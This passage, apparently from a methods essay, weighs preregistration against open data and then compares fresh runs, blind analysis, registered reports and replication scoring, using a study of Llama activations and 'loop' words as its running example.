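Rubin argues that readers need a good reason for the analysis in the paper, access to the data and materials, and evidence that the conclusion survives reasonable alternatives, but don't need to know what the researcher originally planned. Rubin calls openness about the current analysis contemporary transparency, and contrasts it with the historical transparency that preregistration provides. On this view, if a researcher switches from test A to test B, readers only need to judge whether B is a good test. In the jelly-bean example, open data would show that the researcher had tested 20 colours, regardless of the plan.

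The argument is strongest where the problem is poor reasoning. Readers can see that a correlation between norms is a doubtful measure of looping even if they don't know when Dadfar chose it, and preregistration would not have revealed the flaw. Open data from the 50 runs would also let anyone calculate all 30 correlations between Llama's word groups and activation summaries.

Robustness checks are less useful when the researcher has not released every run. Suppose someone tries ten prompts, finds a correlation with one, and publishes complete data for that one. The result could pass every robustness check on those data. Rubin replies that hiding relevant tests is fraud, and that a fraudulent researcher could fake a preregistration too. But many researchers would consider the other nine prompts ordinary development work and omit them without meaning to deceive anyone. A preregistration form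 that asks for the pilot history would prompt an honest researcher to mention them. Vaccaro makes a similar point about open code, which lets others repeat the final experiment but does not reveal earlier versions.

### Other ways to protect a test

Several other methods limit the same choices, and researchers can combine them.

| Method | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh runs for a single test | Chance patterns in the first runs cannot affect the result | The researcher can secretly generate another set |
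| Blind analysis | The researcher can adapt the analysis to the data without seeing the correlation | Someone else has to keep the key |
| Registered report | Reviewers can catch a confound before the runs, and null results get published | Review takes time |
| Replication by others | The original researchers do not control the new runs | An exact copy repeats the original confounds |

The easiest option with language models is to generate new runs. Dadfar could have explored freely in the first 50 runs and then generated 200 more to check the findings. Van Miltenburg and colleagues similarly recommend collecting a new test set after a positive result.

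Blind analysis suits choices that are hard to make in advance. A colleague shuffles the activation summaries among the runs and keeps the original order secret. The researcher can then read the texts, notice that some are repetitive, and settle the word list and exclusion rules without knowing how any choice affects the real correlation. Once these are final, the colleague restores the original order and the researcher runs the test once. With this method, Dadfar could have built the word groups from Llama's own output without raising doubts about the p-values, provided Dadfar had not already seen the unshuffled data.

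Registered reports offer the most protection, because reviewers could have asked for a length adjustment or a roller-coaster list before Dadfar generated any runs. But review is slow. The preregistered papers in van den Akker and colleagues' sample took an average of 258 days from submission to acceptance. A downloadable model will still be available by then, but people may no longer care about it.

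Replication by others is the best protection against private pilot studies, and its success can be measured by degree rather than as a pass or fail. Smith, Zheng and Gelman (2022), in *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research*, propose fitting a model to the first dataset, using it to predict the second, and measuring the prediction error. They then subtract the model's error on held-out parts of the first dataset, so that a poor model is not mistaken for a failed replication.

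Researchers would test the "loop" correlation by fitting a line to Dadfar's 50 runs and using it to predict the autocorrelation in new runs from their loop words. If the correlation of 0.44 held, the average squared error would be about 81% of the variance in autocorrelation. If loop words were unrelated to autocorrelation in the new runs, the error would be about 119% of the variance, worse than predicting the average every time. Researchers should also make predictions from text length alone. If those were just as accurate, the success of the loop-word predictions would not be evidence that the words carry any further information about the activations.
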